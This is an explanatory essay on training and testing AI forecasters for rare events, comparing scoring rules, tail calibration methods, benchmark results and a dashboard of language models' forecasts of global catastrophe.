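The Brier-trained model's small lead on the Brier score disappeared, and the log-trained models were slightly better on average (0.1651 against 0.1662). Average discrimination was identical. The log-trained models kept their advantage on the log score, where all three beat all three Brier-trained models, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the reward made no difference. The log-trained models were also better calibrated on average, though the worst calibrated of them was worse than the best calibrated Brier-trained model.

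It is well established that training helps, and fairly likely that the log score gives somewhat better calibration than the Brier score on questions like these. The experiment is not enough to rank the other three rewards.

### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have the same Brier score and make different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues split each improvement into three parts, using a method that Satopää, Tetlock and others published in 2021. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is the rest. If a model reads the same articles twice and answers 10% the first time and 30% the second, the difference is noise.

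The table shows how much each part contributed to the estimated improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means that this part got worse:

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
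| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

The log-trained and Brier-trained models improved by almost the same amount, but in different ways. The Brier-trained model learned more about what would happen, while the log-trained model's forecasts became steadier. This contrast held across the three seeds, with an estimated probability above 99.9%. That estimate depends on a statistical model of how forecasts vary and on only three training runs per reward, so it is probably too high.

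Averaging several answers removes much of the noise but adds no information. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five answers, the Brier-trained model's score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. Someone who can collect several answers per question may therefore prefer the model whose forecasts are noisier but more informative.

The bias column matters most for rare events. Reduced bias accounts for about 60% to 80% of the improvement under every reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so they probably learned, in part, how often questions of this kind resolve "yes". That knowledge may not carry over to events with a very different base rate.

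### What five rewards can't show about catastrophes

The training questions resolved "yes" 27.0% of the time. At that rate, the 6,400 questions used in the 200 steps would include about 1,700 events. If every question had concerned a 1-in-1,000 event, the run would have included about six events, and 97% of the batches would have had none. Under the log score, it takes about ten events to show that a forecaster understates a risk even tenfold, so six would be too few. Training would have to run for about 54,000 steps to include 1,700 such events.

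The test couldn't have detected errors in tiny probabilities either. The calibration error is calculated by sorting forecasts into ten equal-width groups, the lowest of which runs from 0 to 10%. Suppose half the events in that group have a true probability of 0.1% and the other half 9.9%. A model that swapped the two would have a calibration error of zero, because its average forecast would still match the average true probability of 5%. The 0.1% floor also hid any differences among forecasts below it.

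Beta(2,8) might look like the exception, since Turtel and colleagues describe it as placing more weight on low probabilities. But its low probabilities are not very low. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, the Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 1 and Beta(2,8) gives a threshold q a weight of:

72q(1 − q)⁷

This peaks at 12.5% and falls below the Brier score's weight under about 1.5%. The same scaling gives these weights for all five rewards (for the log score, over the permitted range of 0.1% to 99.9%):

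| Threshold | Log | Brier | Spherical | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 12.5% | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Share of weight from 0.1% to 1% | 17% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

On this scale, the expected penalty for forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% is about half as large under Beta(2,8) as under the Brier score, so Beta(2,8) is better suited to forecasting recessions than extinction.

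The beta family includes rules for much rarer events. Beta(1,99), for example, puts 54% of its weight between 0.1% and 1%, and less than 1% of it above 5%. The sum of two proper rules is also proper, so a developer could add Beta(1,99) to the Brier score and keep an incentive to be accurate about common events. Turtel and colleagues didn't test a reward of this kind. It would make each rare event count for more during training, but the training data would still contain just as few of them.

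### Questions written from the news

A model can also learn the wrong base rate because of how developers get its training questions. Prediction platforms don't have enough questions for large-scale training, so developers use software to write more from news articles. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates questions from daily news.

News mostly reports things that happened. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may report school closures in Nevada this week, but hardly any article reports that schools in Washington are staying open. If software writes questions from articles published after the event, many of the answers will be "yes". One dataset made this way includes a question about whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a specific block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, and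 a forecaster who knows where the question came from can guess the answer.

Paleka and colleagues tested how much such clues help by training a small language model from 2021 on the dataset's multiple-choice questions, without any news articles. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they rebuilt the questions with a newer model and better instructions, the small model was still right 55% of the time.

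Some researchers add altered versions of each question that resolve the other way. A forecaster can then no longer assume that every event happens, but the share of "yes" answers depends on how many variants the researchers write rather than on how often such events happen in the world.

*Future-as-Label*, whose procedure the five-reward experiment followed, avoids the worst of this. The software writes each question using only articles from before a cutoff date, so it has no access to the answer. A separate language model then determines the outcome from later articles. The training seems to generalize, because a model trained on 5,120 of these questions also improved on 293 human-written Metaculus questions, where its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179.

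But the base rate can still go wrong in two ways. The software writes questions about topics already in the news, where an event is more likely to be imminent. It also discards questions that the second model can't resolve with confidence, and when an event doesn't happen, there may be no article to confirm that. Suppose a kind of event happens 1% of the time, and the procedure keeps 95% of the questions that should resolve "yes" but only half of those that should resolve "no". The share of "yes" answers in the training set is then 1.9%. A model trained on these questions with a strictly proper reward would learn to forecast 1.9%, which is the tilted report again, with an outcome weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

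A larger distortion is possible when the model moves from ordinary questions to questions about rare events. If it has learned to start from a base rate of 27%, and the new questions have a base rate of 1%, then its forecast of 5% should be about 0.14%, provided the evidence is equally strong in both settings. A good model might adjust for the difference. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration under this kind of shift as a problem for future work.

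This error makes forecasts of rare events too high, whereas GRPO's division makes them too low. A developer who removed the division without changing the questions could therefore get forecasts that are too high.

### Scoring one threshold can hide a bad tail

All five rewards in the experiment score forecasts on yes/no questions. Taleb objects that such questions use a single threshold and so leave out how large an event might be.

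Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that the choice of scoring rule matters in practice. They asked about 30 language models for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop. They scored the answers at all thresholds with the continuous ranked probability score, and compared each model's scores with its general ability.

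On 50 simulated epidemics, more capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality. When growth was steady and then broke off, more capable models did better (+0.61). The reversal also appeared in US measles records from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Brier scores at a single threshold showed no such decline. The more capable models detected the accelerating trend and raised their 90th percentile to follow it, so they were much further off when the growth stopped.

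Telling the models what the numbers represented improved their forecasts for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on whole distributions as well as single thresholds. The same reasoning applies to training, since a model scored on one threshold per quantity isn't rewarded for getting the rest of the tail right. But their test stops at the 90th percentile, so it doesn't show how well models forecast the last 1%.

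### Penalties for a miscalibrated tail

Weather forecasters have tried to correct models' calibration for extreme events during training. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) forecast wind speed three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of observations, as extreme. Models trained in the usual way were well or fairly well calibrated overall but often badly calibrated for these winds.

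They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

Loss = average score + γ × tail miscalibration

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. Tail miscalibration covers two errors. The model may give extreme winds the wrong total probability, or it may be wrong about how far above the threshold they go. Wessel and colleagues also tried adding a weighted score in place of the penalty, which counts the thresholds above 12.5 twice or more. The table compares both with ordinary training, at γ = 5:

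| Model | Added term | Overall score | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | 4.77% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |
| Simple statistical model | Weighted score | 0.09% worse | 14% worse | 45% better |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 0.12% worse | 16% worse | 2% better |
| Neural network | Weighted score | 0.11% worse | 10% better | 49% better |
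| Generative model | Tail penalty | 0.98% worse | 42% worse | 57% better |
| Generative model | Weighted score | 0.15% worse | 1% better | 49% better |

The 187% loss in the simple model's overall calibration was smaller in absolute terms than the gain in the tail, because its overall calibration was so good to begin with. Even so, the weighted score looks better than the penalty. It improved tail calibration by nearly half for all three models and barely worsened the overall score. It is also a proper score, which the penalty is not, although a model able to represent the true distribution would still do best by reporting it under either.

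Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements. The overall scores were nearly identical, but some networks were reasonably well calibrated for extreme winds and others were severely miscalibrated. Language models could vary in the same way, so two training runs with equal Brier scores might produce very different forecasts of a catastrophe.

Another option is to correct a model after training. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the probability of passing a chosen threshold and the shape of the tail beyond it, without changing the relative probabilities below it. On eight standard datasets, the method improved calibration at the threshold but made overall scores and calibration somewhat worse. It works on models that only the developer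 can retrain, but it has to learn the correction from past cases that passed the threshold.

No one appears to have published a test of a tail penalty on a language model. The Brier term that Damani and colleagues added to their reward improves calibration in general, without singling out small probabilities. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) mentions corrections that researchers have applied to language models' forecasts, such as combining several forecasts and Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into better calibrated ones. A curve fitted to ordinary questions can badly distort very small probabilities. For example, multiplying the log odds by 1.3 lowers a forecast of 40% only to 37%, but lowers 0.1% to 0.013%.

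A tail penalty would also need careful design for yes/no questions. The obvious version compares the average forecast for a set of rare events with how often they happened. Wessel and colleagues measure such gaps as absolute differences. If each batch had 32 questions about events with a 0.1% chance of happening, 97% of batches would contain no event, so a model would minimise the average absolute gap by always forecasting zero. Squaring the gap would avoid this, as would measuring it over tens of thousands of questions at once.

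### The nearest tests on infrequent events

No published test from 2026 seems to have evaluated AI forecasters on a set of questions with a base rate below 1%. The closest tests use events that are uncommon but not that rare.

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, asked whether an index of supply disruption for a country or product would jump in the following month. Jumps occurred in 14.9% of the 4,972 training questions and 10.4% of the 452 test questions. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with the log score:

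| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Jumps among its 46 highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 16 |
| Constant forecast of 14.9% | 0.095 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 4 |
| Untrained model | 0.143 | 0.174 | 6 |

GPT-5 did worse than a forecaster who gave the same probability every time. Its strongest warnings were no better than chance, since 46 questions picked at random would include about five jumps. Training fixed much of this, so a language model can learn to forecast events with a base rate of 10%. But the researchers didn't try other rewards, so the improvement doesn't show that the log score in particular caused it. They also didn't compare the model with a simple statistical forecast based on the index's recent values.

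A test on armed conflict suggests that comparison could matter. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never predicted an escalation in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model, given only eleven numbers about recent events and not the country's name, caught all five but also raised about 17 false alarms.

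As with Finley's tornado forecasts, percentage correct would rank the wrong forecaster higher, with GPT-4o scoring 96% and the statistical model 86%. The test used yes/no predictions, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o would have put the chance of escalation at 4% or at zero.

Questions about rarer events already exist. About half of the ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined concern armed conflict, and one template is for questions about whether a type of violence in a country will rise to more than ten times its recent monthly level. Researchers could score forecasts on those questions separately. If such jumps happen about 1% of the time, researchers would need around 1,100 independent questions to show that a model understates the probability tenfold.

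## How far can AI forecasts of catastrophe be trusted?

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of language models' forecasts of global catastrophe. AI forecasters remain untested on events this rare.

The Forecasting Research Institute forecasts with the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, using at most one model per family. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the first four as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute repeats the process weekly, according to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the unweighted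 median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

The table compares the forecasts of 10 September 2026 with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey that the institute also runs, from May and June. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population:

| Period | AI-caused, AIRO | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, AIRO | Any cause, experts |
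|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was 6%, so the other two must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters, because only two companies built the models and models trained on similar text can share mistakes. If no such catastrophe happens by 2050, that will be only slight evidence for the 1.5% forecast over the 7.5% one, with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 to 1.

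The experts' figure may be lower partly because they expected slower progress. Most of them expected artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a different panel, of 272 AI experts, judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That judgment is incompatible with a 0.3% chance by 2030 unless "catastrophic" meant something far milder in the MIT survey.

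### Evidence of general forecasting skill

AIRO is worth taking seriously mainly because AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting. Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above superforecasters on the platform questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

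A failure to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* raised this objection to an earlier claim, based on only 31 questions, that AI forecasts were as accurate as a human crowd's. ForecastBench has scored AI systems on thousands of questions, but superforecasters had answered only 57 of the platform questions that were resolved by August 2026.

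Metaculus's contests also show bots closing the gap with professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of professionals by 20 points a question. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a gap of 1.25 points for spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead for the bots. By summer the gap was 0.26 points, although Wilson reports that professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten.

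Some sceptical forecasters have changed their minds. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, de Neufville (2026) judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were now close. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the leading bots. The essay attributes much of the bots' success to speed, since a model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour and can base nearly every part of a forecast on explicit historical frequencies.

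Specialised systems have produced most of the best results. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. AIRO uses general-purpose models, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) places about six months behind the specialised systems. In a spring 2026 contest described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an older general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search tool, ranked 33rd against the 54 most active human forecasters. AIRO's models are considerably newer and probably do better, but there is less evidence of their own accuracy than headlines about parity with human forecasters suggest.

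Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to how ForecastBench's human baseline was set, as well as to its age. The superforecasters who set it in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The criticism of ForecastBench is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where current professionals compete with current bots and the result is nearly the same. The institute planned a new human round of ForecastBench for autumn 2026. The Metaculus evidence is limited by its short horizon. Metaculus reports that all 297 scored questions in the spring contest resolved between January and May.

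### How much of the skill comes from market prices

ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price of each platform question from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out that one model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with these prices, and asked whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repeat the market.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tried to answer this with 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, which matters because a few of 527 unskilled entries would beat the market by luck. The Brier Index in this table converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50:

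| Forecast submitted | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Having the market price greatly improved the test models' scores, but they would have scored even better by submitting it unchanged. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did improve on the market price when Dominus tested each of them individually. Testing them individually is reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

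Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market. The test models also lacked the competing systems' tools, so 51.5 understates what a model can do when it searches the news. Questions based on data series have no market price to copy.

AIRO's models have no trustworthy market price to start from when they forecast catastrophes, but they can find earlier human estimates online. AIRO's medians for 2100 are 12.3% for an AI-caused catastrophe and 19% for one from any cause. In the XPT, the experts' medians for the same events were 12% and 20%. The match could easily be a coincidence, and AIRO's figures are far from the expert panel's more recent 5% and 10%. To test how much the models depend on such estimates, the institute could hide all published ones from them and repeat the forecasts. If the medians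 then moved a lot, AIRO would be partly a summary of human opinion rather than a new source of evidence.

### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

Forecasting benchmarks include unlikely events, but a system could reach the top of ForecastBench's leaderboard even if it understated every 0.1% risk tenfold. About half of the benchmark's platform questions have a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Under its Brier score, however, forecasting 0.01% for an event with a 0.1% chance worsens the score by only 0.00000081 on average. The difference between Cassi's and the superforecasters' scores relative to the market is 0.0047, nearly 6,000 times as large.

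No other track record could soon show whether AI forecasts of catastrophe can be trusted. Even under the log score, distinguishing a true yearly risk of 0.1% from a forecast of 0.01% takes about 10,800 independent yearly outcomes. AIRO's weekly runs produce 52 sets of forecasts a year, but there is still only one year of outcomes to score them against.

The models also lose their main advantage when there are no historical frequencies to look up. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that comparisons with the industrial revolution or past accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, so numerical estimates aren't justified well enough for policymaking. This is a strong argument against treating an estimate of 6% as a measurement, but it gives no reason to think the real risk is lower.

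### Underestimating AI progress

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on forecasts of AI progress, which have often been too low. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

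One surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in 20. But the XPT's forecasters had also underestimated AI progress on all four of the results the institute checked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over that period, this is about 6% a year, and the event happened within a year.

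Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they underestimated AI's results on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but slightly overestimated them on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, where the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 81%.

If forecasters underestimate progress, their estimates of catastrophe are probably too low too, and the expert panel's answers indicate roughly how much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. Learning that progress will be rapid should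 therefore raise their overall estimate from 2% to about 5%. That is a smaller change than replacing Opus 5's forecast with GPT-6 Astra's.

This correction relies on the experts being right about how progress affects risk. They mostly argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

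### Do the forecasts fit together?

Researchers can check AI forecasts for consistency without waiting for a catastrophe. They can ask a model the same question for ten dates and ten levels of harm, a task that might tire a person. De Neufville mentions that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply the rules of probability, so these checks could find errors.

AIRO's forecasts for different dates imply a yearly risk for each period in between. The last column below subtracts the AI-caused risk from the total:

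| Period | Yearly risk, AI-caused | Yearly risk, other causes |
|---|---|---|
| The first 12 months | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| From then until the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.10% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.11% |

The AI-caused risk rises fourteenfold after the first year. Rapid progress might justify that, although the expert panel's forecasts imply a nearly constant yearly risk of 0.06% to 0.09% throughout the century. The rise in the other column is harder to defend, because wars, pandemics and asteroids would have to become six times as dangerous after September 2027, then less dangerous again after 2030.

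Part of the rise from the 12-month forecasts to the 2030 forecasts may come from slow disasters, since a pandemic that begins late in the 12 months might not kill a tenth of humanity before they end. AI could also make wars and pandemics more likely without being the direct cause. These forecasts are medians, so repeating the calculation for each model separately would be a better test. Still, the most likely explanation is that the 12-month forecasts are too low, the 2030 forecasts are too high, or both. A reader could reasonably put the probability of an AI catastrophe next year anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1%.

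A similar check compares the expert panel's forecasts for different levels of harm. The panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. AIRO treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths. A catastrophe that kills 800 million is nearly 18,000 times as large, but the panel gave it a 2% chance, which is only about 30 times lower. Each tenfold increase in size therefore divides the probability by only about 2.2. In a fat-tailed distribution with a tail index of 1, the probability would fall tenfold each time, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.0035%.

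The experts haven't necessarily contradicted themselves. They may expect a catastrophe to happen in a completely different way from ordinary accidents, for example because people lose control of a very powerful system. If so, a good record of forecasting cyberattacks and industrial accidents, which can be checked within a few years, would be weak evidence that the 2% is accurate.

### Changing the wording

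A change of wording drastically changed the public's estimates of the chance of extinction. Researchers could test whether wording also affects AI forecasters in only hours, by asking one copy of a model for a percentage, another for a "1-in-X" chance, and a third for the probability that no catastrophe occurs.

Repeating each version many times would separate random variation in a model's answers from systematic differences between percentages and odds. Averaging reduces the random variation, but averaging within one format won't remove a systematic difference, and nobody can say which format brings out the better forecast. For the 12-month forecast, even a shift from 0.01% to 0.1% would be as large as the range of uncertainty that the dates suggest.

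AIRO's weekly schedule allows a simple version of this test, because the forecasts should barely change in a week with no relevant news. Large movements in such weeks would be a reason not to treat smaller ones as meaningful when they follow a new model's release or a safety incident. Changing any of the four models can also move the median when nothing in the world has changed, so the institute would need to run the old and new models side by side for a while.

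### Conditional forecasts

Policymakers mostly want to know how an action would change the risk. AIRO's models forecast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then forecast catastrophes assuming the score is higher or lower than expected. The median forecast for March 2027 was a score of 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42, which would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

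Conditional forecasts must average to the overall forecast. If the risk is 1.42 times the overall forecast across the better half of possible scores, it must be 0.58 times the overall forecast across the other half. A model's forecasts would be inconsistent if it raised them for fast progress without lowering them for slow progress.

According to Alexander, the institute tested AI systems on these questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they had partly misunderstood what a conditional question was. Researchers Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought the models were gradually improving but still worse than top superforecasters. They expected a better measurement within a few months.

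AI conditional forecasts can be compared with human ones. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, biology and biosecurity experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. They raised this to 1.5% assuming that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Putting the same question to AIRO's models would show whether their estimates rise as much, though not whose increase is right.

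Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a policy would achieve. In Alexander's example, a bad economy helps the opposition win an election. A forecaster might correctly expect a worse economy if the opposition wins, even if its policies would do no harm. Likewise, a high score on the capabilities index might be more likely if companies are racing and cutting corners on safety. Some of the extra risk would then come from the race, and slowing the rise in scores alone would not remove it. One proposed solution is to have AI forecast many combinations of such factors, a task that would exhaust human forecasters, but Alexander knows of no study of how well this works.

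### Testing forecasters on Freeciv

Freeciv is an open-source strategy game in which players build competing civilisations. Merrill and colleagues had computer players start games, froze each one at a chosen turn, and gave language models a written report on the state of the game world. The models forecast what would happen later in the game. They might estimate the chance that the Romans would have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60, or give five percentiles for the amount. Since the games were new, no model could have read about the results.

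At the shortest horizon, more capable models gave better percentile forecasts, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest horizon, they gave worse ones (−0.42). This decline appeared in forecasts of money, territory, population and number of cities, which often fell during games, but not in forecasts of technology or overall score, which rarely fell. As in the simulated epidemics, the more capable models had extrapolated growth that later stopped. On yes/no questions, they did better even at the longest horizon (+0.45).

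The estimate of −0.42 is uncertain on its own, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02, but the measles and epidemic data showed the same pattern. Training models to act as assistants may contribute to it. Merrill and colleagues also compared raw Llama 3.1 models of two sizes with versions that the developer had trained as assistants. On simulated epidemics that peaked and declined, the assistant version's long-range error was at least ten times the raw model's in 41% of cases for the smaller size and 63% for the larger one.

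This matters for AIRO because the institute selects its models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Merrill and colleagues also used to measure capability. AI progress may also be a trend that accelerates and then breaks. If the models extend it too far, their forecasts of catastrophe could be too high, whereas the record of underestimating AI progress suggests they are too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. The models in the study scored between 114 and 155 on the index, well below the 176 that AIRO's models forecast for the best system in March 2027, so newer models may behave differently.

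Freeciv could also provide the missing test of tiny probabilities, because researchers can replay a saved game as often as they like. In 100,000 replays, a collapse with a 0.1% chance would happen about 100 times, enough to show that a forecast of 0.01% was too low. Researchers could also test causal forecasts by changing one thing in the saved game and replaying it to measure the effect.

No one appears to have published results for events this rare. Alexander notes that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, so a model that passed a test in the game might still be wrong about AI. But if a model couldn't tell 0.1% from 0.01% in the game, there would be no reason to trust forecasts that precise from it about human survival.
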